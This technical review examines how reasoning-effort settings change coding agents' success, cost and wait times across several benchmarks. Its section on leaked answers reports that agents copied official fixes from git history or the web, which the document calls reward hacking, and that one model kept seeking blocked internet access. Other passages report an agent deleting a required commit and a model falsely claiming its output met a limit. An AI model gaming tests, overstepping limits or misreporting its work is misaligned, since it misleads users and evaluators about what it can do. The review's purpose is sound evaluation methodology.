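On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls per run at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* that the kind of extra work depends on the task. They ran Kimi K3, whose full reasoning trace is visible, with reasoning off and at low, high and max effort.

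At higher effort settings, the agent took more turns on SWE-bench Verified, and the share of its reasoning used to check results grew more than any other. In customer-service tasks, it took about the same number of turns at every setting but reasoned more in each turn when effort was higher. Across all the tasks, including customer service and general tool use, success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, with no measurable further gain at max.

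To study checking more closely, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in runs on 30 tasks from each of their two agent benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more often at the higher of the two settings compared, whether they solved a task at both settings or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

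Extra checks made no difference to the result in those two groups. But the comparison leaves out the tasks whose result changed between settings, and checking may have helped with those.

Some of the models' own checks missed what the benchmark tested. In a Terminal-Bench task called dna-insert, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test found that it didn't, while the low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At max effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the benchmark required it to keep, while its lower-effort run passed.

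An agent bases its checks on its own understanding of the task, so if it has misread a requirement or never considered a risk, it can run many checks without finding the problem. In the security study described earlier, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for a file importer, but the importer still read files unsafely.

Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. But an agent with a result to check has often already got further than one that is stuck, so checking may be partly a sign of success rather than its cause.

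Training can also encourage more checking than users want. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes an unfinished coding model that scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro than its predecessor. Reinforcement learning had also made the model tend to overthink and verify its work excessively. Cognition considers this a problem for users that the benchmark doesn't capture.

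Turning reasoning off can make a run longer. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Zeng and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as much text in its messages and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort, and used a larger share of its visible output to interpret the results of its commands.

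Each extra action also gives the model new information. That may be why Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Inkling solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off than at low effort.

### Does it help to keep earlier reasoning?

Keeping old reasoning traces can save an agent from working out the same things again, but a long history can make it harder for the model to find the information it needs.

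In *SWE-AGILE*, Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on SWE-bench Verified. With reasoning off, it solved almost none of the tasks. When it reasoned before each action, it solved 15.8% if the scaffold deleted earlier reasoning traces and 12.4% if the scaffold kept them all. The researchers suspect that the long history was harder to use, though they note that Qwen3's training may also have contributed to the lower score.

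They then trained the model to use a compromise. At each step, the model reasons in full, writes a short summary of that reasoning and acts. The scaffold keeps the full reasoning from the last two to five steps and replaces older reasoning with the summaries. It always keeps the commands and their results.

The trained model solved 24.1% of the tasks. It wrote about 820 tokens of reasoning per step, compared with 1,075 for the untrained model that lost its earlier traces, which suggests that it repeated less of its earlier work. A version trained on ordinary examples and then with reinforcement learning solved only 16.0%. But those examples also lacked the detailed reasoning that Lian and colleagues had added to theirs, so the scaffold's handling of old traces doesn't explain the whole difference.

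Kimi K3, a much larger model, does seem to use its earlier reasoning. Zeng and colleagues stopped it partway through runs on SWE-bench Verified and generated 16 possible next turns with the earlier reasoning and 16 without it. Removing all the earlier reasoning significantly changed the mix of next actions at 25.0% of the points tested. Removing only passages that another model had marked as wasteful, such as repeated plans, significantly changed the mix at 3.0% of the points, no more than would be expected by chance with their 5% threshold.

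A second experiment removed reasoning while the agent was working. Each time Kimi K3 had reasoned about its next step, the software deleted some or all of that reasoning and had the model choose its action again. Later turns included only the shortened version:

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas (general tool use) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding | 89.5% | 62.3% |
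| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Repetition and padding made up 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, and the agent did just as well without them. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success by 16 points. Because this removed both the current and the earlier reasoning, the drop doesn't show how much keeping the earlier reasoning helps on its own.

These results fit DeepSeek's decision to keep earlier reasoning in V4's tool-using conversations, but they don't support keeping every word. The Qwen3-8B result also shows that a model may do worse when given traces it doesn't normally receive.

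### Finding the answer instead of working it out

SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs that programmers have already fixed in real projects. In the original version, the agent's copy of each project could include its full git history, a record of every change that could contain the official fix. An agent could therefore search the history and copy the fix.

Agents opened the official fix more often at higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol did so on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. In one task from the Open Library project, runs with reasoning off and at extra-high effort both counted as successes. With reasoning off, the agent repaired the code from the description of the bug. At extra-high effort, it did the same, then searched the git history, found the official fix, replaced its own file with the official one and confirmed that the two matched exactly before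 submitting.

The researchers repeated the tests after removing the old history and blocking internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online in 68.2% of its runs at extra-high effort and 9.1% at low effort. With these restrictions, its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at extra-high effort and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low effort, so extra-high effort no longer had any advantage over low.

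The same comparison for all eight models shows how much the leak inflated the benefit of effort. This table gives the change in the number of solved tasks, out of 44, between each model's lowest reasoning level and the highest level tested:

| Model | Answers available | Leak closed |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | +21 | +13 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +20 | +4 |
| Kimi K3 | +12 | +7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +11 | +8 |
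| Claude Sonnet 5 | +11 | −3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +7 | +5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | +2 | −5 |

At higher effort, agents solved an average of 11.4 more tasks when the answers were available and 3.6 more after the leak was closed, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit disappeared. The exact fraction is uncertain because each model attempted each task once per setting. Blocking the internet may also have stopped agents from reading legitimate documentation. But the benefit shrank for every model, and at the highest setting all eight models solved fewer tasks after the leak was closed.

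Sun and colleagues based their correction on work at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's report on that work, found that Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. Most of the agents that looked for a fix found it on the public web, so removing the git history alone would not prevent this.

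Jain also compared effort levels on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with several programming languages. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8:

| Effort | Standard set-up | History and internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| High | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Extra-high | 88.9% | 80.7% |
| Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |

More effort still helped under the restrictions, but the improvement from low to max was about 8 points instead of 12. The gain from high to max shrank the most, from 8.1 points to 2.8. OpenAI's models generally lost less from the restrictions, so a correction measured on one model won't necessarily fit another.

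These findings cast doubt on any published effort curve from a test that uses old public bugs, unless the publisher blocked access to the fixes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official copies of SWE-Bench Pro in one widely used evaluation tool may still be vulnerable. A programmer may be happy for an agent to copy an existing fix in everyday work, but a new bug in a private project has no fix to copy, so a curve that includes leaked answers overstates how much high effort helps with such bugs.

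### Effort curves for current models

Jain prefers tests based on private code, such as CursorBench, where agents are less likely to find a published answer. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. They involve several files and are deliberately ambiguous, and they include planning and code review as well as editing. Cursor's results for version 4.1 include two of Anthropic's newest models:

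| Effort | Claude Fable 5.2: score | Steps per task | Claude Opus 5.5: score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56.5% | 77 | 54.5% | 64 |
| Extra-high | 58.8% | 122 | 56.7% | 95 |
| Max | 61.3% | 295 | 58.1% | 144 |

Both models improve at every level, but each additional point takes many more steps. Fable 5.2 gains about five points between high and max effort but takes almost four times as many steps. Gemini 4 Carbon gained about as much between low and medium effort, from 55.0% to 60.4%, but took fewer steps at medium (83 instead of 127). A low setting can therefore lead to more steps, as turning reasoning off did in other models.

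Scores followed similar curves on earlier versions of the test. On Cursor's version 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 52.5% at medium effort, 56.0% at both high and extra-high, and 57.8% at max. On Cursor's version 3.2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.5% at high effort, 64.5% at extra-high, and 67.2% at max. Its score did not drop between high and extra-high on these tasks as it had on Terminal-Bench, which is consistent with that drop being partly chance.

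Scores can stay flat as effort rises for reasons other than the model. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Claude Opus 5 initially got 29 of 31 operations working on a computer-aided design task, which seemed to leave room for improvement. But both failures were caused by errors in the researchers' checking program. After they fixed it, Opus 5 scored 31 out of 31 at all five effort levels, so the task could no longer show whether more effort improved the result.

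Companies also compare models running at different effort settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 with extra-high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% with medium effort. The difference reflects both the models and their settings.

The prompt and the scaffold affect the result too. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found that the wording of a prompt could change how much an agent reasoned and checked its work on the same task. A change that made an agent more efficient in one scaffold could have a different effect in another. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one scaffold as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort setting.

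## What does extra reasoning cost, and when is a different model the cheaper choice?

Agents take more steps at higher effort, and each step adds to the user's bill and waiting time. A developer who finds this too expensive can lower the effort setting or switch to a cheaper model. Developers who want a shorter wait can also pay some companies more to run the same model faster.

### One request

Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it generates:

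cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, at 54 tokens per second. Suppose that the new version generates 50 tokens per second and receives a request of 3,000 tokens for a function that takes 500 tokens to write:

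| | Trace of 500 tokens | Trace of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.024 | $0.024 |
| Output | $0.040 | $0.340 |
| Total cost | $0.064 | $0.364 |
| Time to generate | 20 seconds | 170 seconds |

The longer trace makes the request almost six times as expensive and more than eight times as slow.

The length of the request has little effect on the wait, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its output one token at a time. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, a study of what coding agents consume, estimated the difference from about 515,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model:

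seconds = 1.457 + 0.00004266 × input tokens + 0.004999 × output tokens

Generating one token took as long as reading about 117. Reading the 3,000-token request would add only about an eighth of a second. Current models run at different speeds, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

### An agent that rereads its history

In an agent, input matters much more, because every call sends the history again. If the first call has P tokens of input, each later call adds g tokens to the history, and the agent makes n calls, then:

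total input = n × P + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that makes twice as many calls rereads about four times as much history.

In the following invented example, GPT-6.2 Astra starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each command returns 1,500 tokens, and the scaffold keeps everything, including the reasoning. The call counts are close to GPT-5.6-sol's averages at low and extra-high effort on SWE-Bench Pro.

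| | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 15 | 28 |
| Output per call | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Total input | 360,000 tokens | 1,225,000 tokens |
| Total output | 7,500 tokens | 28,000 tokens |
| Cost without caching | $3.18 | $10.92 |
| Cost with caching | $0.81 | $2.35 |

Without caching, about 90% of the cost at either setting is for input. Prompt caching reduces the input cost. The company stores the model's calculations for a piece of text, so that a later request beginning with the same text doesn't have to repeat them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, storing text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs $0.40. In the example, the agent stores each part of the history once and reads it back at the lower price in every later call.

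Caching cuts the cost by about three quarters or more in both columns. It also raises the output's share of the cost, from 10% to 48% at higher effort, so a developer who already uses caching can save proportionally more by shortening the model's reasoning.

The saving depends on using the stored text before it expires. Anthropic says its five-minute storage pays for itself after one later read, and its one-hour storage, which costs more, after two. If a programmer returns to the higher-effort session after the 30 minutes, storing its 77,500 tokens again costs about 78 cents. Switching models partway through a task has a similar effect, because models don't share a cache. A scaffold that deletes old reasoning may lose the discount on the text after it, since the history no longer matches the stored version.

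According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, caching can cut the delay for long prompts by about 60% and the cost by up to about 97%.

### Tasks that every setting solves

Sun and colleagues measured how much a higher setting costs when it doesn't change the result. For each model, they looked only at tasks it solved at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, as the number of calls almost doubled. Input accounted for $0.17 of the cost at low effort and $0.60 at extra-high, which leaves $0.10 and $0.64 for output. Longer runs and more text per call therefore contributed about equally to the increase.

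These runs used the version of the test in which agents could find the official fix, and agents used some of the extra calls to look it up. But higher effort still cost more after the researchers blocked access to the fix. On the 10 to 20 tasks that each model always solved, the highest setting then cost between 1.8 and 25.6 times as much as the lowest reasoning setting, depending on which of the eight models was used.

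The increase was smaller on Terminal-Bench, at 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times for Claude Sonnet 5. On DeepSWE's long tasks, it was 4.2 and 5.2 times, respectively. Input made up 69 to 91% of the cost on DeepSWE, and reasoning tokens never more than 15%. On long tasks, most of the added cost of higher effort can therefore come from rereading the history rather than from reasoning.

The largest increase Sun and colleagues report is 42 times the cost of the lowest setting. It is the maximum across four benchmarks, two of which consist of mathematics and science questions, so it isn't a typical figure for programming.

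Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. In one of the two agent benchmarks, GPT-5.6-luna's tasks cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. It made about four times as many calls, and because each call processes the earlier context again, that can mean up to 16 times as much repeated input. Its input cost rose about twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, far more than it saved on reasoning tokens. The amounts are tiny because luna is very cheap, but the same could happen with an expensive model.

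These comparisons leave out failed runs, which can be the most expensive. Fan and colleagues tested older models on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o-mini in the SWE-agent scaffold, failed attempts averaged 8.9 million tokens and successful ones 1.9 million. The agent kept trying, and each call included a longer history, an effect the researchers call a "token snowball".

Scaffolds that follow a fixed sequence of steps have less of this problem. Agentless always searches for the relevant code, writes several possible repairs and then tests them, and it made about as many calls when it failed as when it succeeded. An agent with an open-ended loop needs a limit on calls or spending to get the same protection.

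### What is the wait worth?

Sun and colleagues also put a price on the user's time:

full cost = price of all tokens + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

The cost of waiting is based on $33.54 an hour, the average wage in the United States. A user would wait about six minutes for GPT-5.6-sol's output on an always-solved SWE-Bench Pro task at extra-high effort, which raises the cost of the task from $1.24 to $4.62. Across the agent comparisons, waiting made up 58% to 98% of the full cost.

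This estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text. People often work on something else during that time, which would lower the cost of waiting. But the estimate also leaves out the time the agent spends running commands and any cost of switching between tasks.

Research on switching between tasks is older than coding agents. Mark, Gudith and Klocke found in *The cost of interrupted work* (2008) that people made up for interruptions by working faster but felt more stressed. In 2009, Leroy described "attention residue", where people perform worse on a new task because they are still thinking about the last one. Together, the studies suggest that filling every pause with other work can add to a programmer's stress or hurt their performance. They don't show how a two-minute wait for an agent affects a programmer, or at what point waiting becomes worse than switching.

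The acceptable delay also depends on the kind of work. An autocompletion has to appear before the programmer has typed past it. At 50 tokens per second, 100 tokens of reasoning take two seconds, and someone who types four characters a second has written eight more by then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) presents a smaller version of the company's coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the same reasoning takes a tenth of a second, so some reasoning could be possible even for autocompletion.

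In interactive editing, the programmer asks for a change, reads the result and asks for another. A wait of 20 seconds may be acceptable once but is tiresome after every small correction. Delays matter even more during an outage, because the problem may get worse while engineers wait. For this reason, OpenAI reports that its engineers use a high-speed mode by default to investigate incidents, though this is a company's account of its own product.

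Developers can get a discount if they accept a delay. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of eligible background requests if it has two hours to complete them, and 40% if it has eight. Anthropic takes 50% off requests submitted in batches. These discounts suit large numbers of independent tasks, such as writing a test for every function in a project. They suit an agent less well if its scaffold submits each step as a separate request, because with a wait of up to two hours per call, a run of 28 calls could take 56 hours.

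### Running the same model faster

Lower effort saves time by making the model generate fewer tokens. A company can also use faster hardware or give each request more computing power to deliver the same tokens sooner. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic offers the same speedup for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at twice the normal price.

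OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 14 times as fast, at up to 750 tokens per second, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. The later version for GPT-6.1 Sol is slower. 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its top speed as 300 tokens per second, which is eight times the standard speed in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and six times the standard speed in the API.

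For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. The next table shows the cost of the single request from the start of this section at both prices, assuming Ultrafast is six times as fast. The last two columns add the cost of the user's waiting time, first at the average US wage and then at the average for software developers, $71.20 an hour.

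| Option | Tokens | Wait | Full cost, average wage | Full cost, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trace, standard speed | $0.06 | 20 s | $0.25 | $0.46 |
| Long trace, standard speed | $0.36 | 170 s | $1.95 | $3.73 |
| Long trace, Ultrafast until February | $1.09 | 28 s | $1.36 | $1.65 |
| Long trace, Ultrafast from March | $2.18 | 28 s | $2.45 | $2.74 |

If the short trace is enough, it is by far the cheapest option. If the task needs the long trace, Ultrafast can be worth its higher price when somebody is waiting for the result, but it is a waste of money when nobody is. After the price rises in March, Ultrafast would still be worth it for a developer but not for someone on the average wage.

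Faster generation shortens only the time a model spends writing. Using Qwen3-32B, Agentless spent an average of 728 seconds on local work, such as running tests, and 209 seconds on calls to the model. Making those calls eight times as fast would shorten the run by about 20%. SWE-agent spent 22 seconds on local work and 225 on calls, so the same speedup would shorten its runs by about 80%. A developer with a slow test suite may gain more from speeding up the tests than the model.

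Standard speeds are rising too. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told an interviewer that OpenAI's standard speeds had increased by about 60% in three months, according to 许 in *OpenAI高管预判*. He expects speeds like Ultrafast's to become close to normal within one or two years. People would then spend less time waiting for long reasoning traces, but the higher speed would not in itself make the tokens cheaper.

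### Higher effort or a larger model?

Changing the model can affect the price as much as changing the effort setting. In a set of tests that covers more than programming, Artificial Analysis found that the cost of a task varied up to fourfold between GPT-6 Astra's effort settings. Per token, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Haiku could generate a trace 80 times as long for the same money, but at the same speed, that would take 80 times as long.

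Raschka compares the cost curves of the three GPT-5.6 models, using results from Artificial Analysis. Each curve shows how one model's score and cost rise with its effort setting. The curves overlap, so a smaller model at higher effort can reach about the same score as a larger one at lower effort. He adds that the exact shape of the curves depends on the benchmark.

The table, based on the DeepSWE results that Sun and colleagues analysed, shows what happens if a model gets up to two attempts at each task, both at the same effort setting. The last column divides the average cost by the share of tasks solved, so it includes the cost of failures.

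| Model and effort | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, low | 2.8% | $0.03 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, extra-high | 70.6% | $0.43 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, low | 34.7% | $0.61 | $1.75 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, extra-high | 72.0% | $2.38 | $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, low | 59.6% | $1.69 | $2.83 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra-high | 79.9% | $6.04 | $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 43.8% | $3.81 | $8.69 |
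| Claude Sonnet 5, extra-high | 64.2% | $17.61 | $27.43 |

Luna is the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models and sol the largest. Luna at extra-high effort solved more tasks than sol at low effort, for a quarter of the cost. Luna at low effort cost the least per task, but it failed so often that each solved task cost more than at extra-high. A developer who tested luna only at low effort would have missed the best value in the table.

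Sol at extra-high effort still solved the most tasks. It solved about nine more per hundred than luna at the same setting and cost $5.62 more per task, or roughly $60 for each additional task solved. That is cheap if the bug would take a programmer half a day to fix, but expensive if it would take ten minutes.

The order can change on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench, sol at low effort solved more tasks than luna at extra-high, its highest tested setting.

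The strongest current models also overlap in performance at different effort levels. In the CursorBench results from the previous section, Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at high. Opus took almost a quarter more steps per task but costs half as much per output token. If both models write about the same amount of text per step, Opus's output would cost about 60% as much as Fable's. The saving on the whole task would be smaller, because cached text costs the same to read with either model and Opus rereads more of it.

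The price per token can also be misleading when one model uses far fewer tokens than another. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a combined measure of coding agents at about 60% of the cost, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the comparison.

### Knowledge or thoroughness?

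Testing every model at every effort setting is expensive, and Hallie suggests a quicker way to decide whether to change the model or the setting. The developer first checks that the request was clear and included all the necessary information. If it did, the next step is to work out whether the model lacked knowledge or used too little effort. Higher effort may help if the model skipped a file or never ran the tests. If it read everything and worked through the problem thoroughly but is still confidently wrong, it probably needs replacing with a more capable one.

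Hallie also describes when each change saves money. On routine work, a smaller model usually gets the same result for less. On hard work near the limit of its ability, it may need many steps where a larger model needs only a few, so the larger model can cost less per task despite its higher price. She illustrates both cases with curves that aren't based on real measurements, and the DeepSWE results only partly support her account. Those tasks are long and difficult, yet the small luna model at extra-high effort was much cheaper than either larger GPT-5.6 model. Luna's own results do fit her test, because its score rose from 2.8% to 70.6% at a higher setting, so it clearly had the ability to solve many of the tasks it had failed.

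Some developers also offer separate coding models that answer without a reasoning trace, and either type can be the better choice. In the IQuest-Coder results described earlier, the direct model with 14 billion parameters did slightly better on recent contest problems than the reasoning model with 7 billion. The direct model needs roughly twice as much computation per token because it is twice the size, but it would need less overall if the reasoning model's trace more than doubled the length of its output, which almost any trace does.

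But the reasoning model with 14 billion parameters scored well above even a Qwen3 model with 235 billion that answered without reasoning. On problems that require finding an algorithm, using a much larger model may not replace reasoning. Developers of agents should also count model calls, since an agent without reasoning may make many short ones.

Upgrading to a newer model can also reduce token use. One customer quoted on Anthropic's site says that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5 at high effort with 20 to 25% fewer output tokens. Anthropic chose the quotation for its marketing, so it only justifies testing the new model at a lower effort setting.

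### Scoring success under a budget

Most benchmarks rank systems by the share of tasks they solve. Fan and colleagues instead gave more credit to systems that solve tasks cheaply or quickly. They set a maximum for each resource, such as 2 million tokens or 30 minutes per issue, and plotted the share of issues solved as the resource was used up. The score is the area under that curve, which is equivalent to:

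score = sum over solved issues of (1 − amount used ÷ maximum) ÷ number of issues

If an agent solves an issue with 500,000 of its 2 million tokens, the issue counts as 0.75. An issue that the agent fails counts as zero, however little it cost. These were the results for five scaffolds using Qwen3-32B:

| Scaffold | Issues solved | Score for tokens | Score for model time | Score for local computing time |
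|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0% | 46.7% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| OpenHands | 34.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28.0% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 27.7% |
| Agentless-Mini | 28.0% | 27.5% | 27.2% | 28.0% |

Agentless solved the most issues and used its tokens efficiently, but did worse than AutoCodeRover and OpenHands on both measures of time. It creates many possible repairs and runs tests on them, which takes a lot of local computation.

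The result for local computing time is easy to confirm. Agentless averaged 678 seconds per solved issue, or 38% of the 30-minute maximum, so it should keep about 62% of its 48 points. That gives 29.9, close to the published score. The score for model time is harder to explain. Agentless averaged 151 seconds of model time per solved issue, which should leave it with about 44 points, enough to stay in first place, so the change in ranking on that measure is doubtful.

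The choice of maximum also affects the ranking. By the same calculation, AutoCodeRover leads Agentless on local computing time if the maximum is below about 54 minutes, and Agentless leads above that. The first ranking is more useful to a programmer waiting for a repair, and the second to a team that runs its agents overnight. Fan and colleagues also switched off parallel processing to make the comparison fair. With it on, Agentless could test several repairs at once and shorten the user's wait.

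The study tested only 50 issues, the two leading scaffolds differ by five solved issues, and all three models are now old. Developers could still use the scoring method to compare effort settings and choose one that suits the time available. For example, a model at maximum effort might rank first with a budget of eight hours but last with a budget of one minute.

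## Can a system predict how much reasoning a task or step needs?

A developer who picks one effort setting for a whole product uses it both for renaming a variable and for tracing a rare crash. An adaptive budget instead sets the amount of reasoning for each task or step, so the system has to estimate how hard the work is before it uses the tokens. Researchers have tried estimating this from the task description, the model's uncertainty as it writes, the agreement between two quick drafts, and the first few steps of an agent's run. For code, estimates made after starting the work look more promising than those based on the description alone, although most of the evidence comes from small or older models.

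### Letting the model choose from the description

The easiest method is to ask the model. Sun and colleagues showed each model a task and the model's available effort levels, and told it to pick the lowest level at which it expected to solve the task. The prompt explained that longer thinking takes more time and money, and that it often decides the result on a hard task but doesn't help on an easy one. The model had to reply in one line, without attempting the task. The researchers kept roughly 12,000 choices, which cost $44 in total, or less than half a cent each.

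They compared these choices with two alternatives. Random allocation assigns each task an effort level without using any information about the task. An "oracle" uses the results of all the runs to pick the cheapest level that solved the task, or the cheapest level overall if none did. On Terminal-Bench, the models' own choices had no consistent advantage over random allocation in either cost or success.

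Kimi K3 also chose its own effort on the 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It solved 79.5%, the same as with random allocation, and cost 3.1% less. Its scores at low, high and max effort were 65.9%, 79.5% and 93.2%, which also average 79.5%. There was therefore no sign that it chose higher effort for the tasks that needed it. These runs used the version of the test in which agents could find the official fixes, so all the scores are probably too high.

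The oracle estimates how much a perfect choice of level could gain, but the estimate is too high because each agent task ran only once per level and the oracle counts every lucky success. If a model solves a task half the time at each of five levels, at least one of the five runs will succeed 97% of the time. The oracle would then almost always appear to find the right level, even though no level is better than another. Part of the gap between the models and the oracle is therefore luck that no system could predict.

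### What a bug report leaves out

A contest problem usually states everything a programmer needs to solve it, but a bug report may describe only a symptom. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Router* that one of two similar reports can come from a typo in one place and the other from a fault that requires changes to several modules. An agent learns which kind of bug it has by opening files, running tests and reading error messages, and it often spends many of its turns finding the bug before fixing it.

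Suppose half of all bug reports with a certain description come from typos, which a $0.10 run can fix, and the other half come from larger faults that need a $1 run. A system that reads only the description must either pay $1 every time or leave half of the bugs unfixed. If it can tell the two apart after the first $0.02 of the cheaper run, it pays $0.10 for a typo and $1.02 for a larger fault, an average of $0.56.

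Son and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a system always makes the best possible decision from what it knows, seeing the first few turns never worsens its expected result, and improves it if those turns contain information that would change the decision. The proof ignores the resources needed to collect the information. It also assumes that the system interprets the information perfectly, but a real system has to learn what the first turns mean from a limited number of examples.

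### Training a model to decide whether to reason

Models can also learn when to reason. Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, trained a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to start its reply with either a full reasoning trace or an empty one. They wanted to maximize:

weight of performance × average score − weight of reasoning × share of responses with reasoning

Another model first labelled training requests as needing reasoning or not, based on written principles about complexity and subject. The ByteDance model learned to imitate responses of both kinds. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

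reward = quality − α₁ × missing reasoning − α₂ × unnecessary reasoning − γ × format error

Each of the last three terms is 1 if its problem occurs and 0 otherwise. Raising α₁ makes the model reason more often, and raising α₂ makes it reason less often. Unlike the training for fixed effort settings, this training puts no label in the prompt and leaves the decision to the model.

The model could easily lose this ability. One stage of training used only mathematics, where reasoning almost always helps, and afterwards the model reasoned about nearly everything. On 1,000 everyday requests, it decided correctly whether to reason only 50.6% of the time. Lou and colleagues fixed this by ignoring the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning when they calculated the training error in that stage. That token determines whether the trace is empty. The model could still learn mathematics,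 but the stage no longer taught it to reason every time, and its decisions were right 81.3% of the time.

They then trained four versions with different penalties and tested them on 15 benchmarks:

| Model | Responses with reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 0% | 47.7% |
| α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7% |
| α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| α₁ = 0.3, α₂ = 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3% |
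| α₁ = 0.3, α₂ = 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| Always reasons | 100% | 65.0% |

The version that reasoned on 53.3% of the questions scored 62.8%. Sending a random 53.3% of the questions to the model that always reasons, and the rest to the one that never does, would score about 56.9%, so this version chose the right questions much more often than chance. But every version scored slightly lower than the model that always reasoned.

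AdaptThink starts from a model that always reasons and teaches it to stop doing so where it can. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, maximize the share of responses without reasoning, on the condition that accuracy doesn't fall below the original model's. During training, each attempt at a problem gets this score:

score = correctness + δ if there was no reasoning − the original model's average correctness on the problem

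The bonus δ is the amount of accuracy the researchers would give up to skip the trace. If δ is 0.05 and the model is right 93% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it, skipping the trace scores higher (0.98 compared with 0.95). If the figures are 40% and 75%, reasoning scores higher. The bonus is the same whether the trace is 500 tokens long or 10,000, so it only roughly reflects the compute saved by skipping the trace.

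At the start of training, the model never skips its reasoning, so it would have no examples of skipping to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore made half of the attempts begin with the marker that closes the reasoning, and the other half with a word that usually starts a trace, such as "Alright". On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method shortened responses by 53% on average and raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

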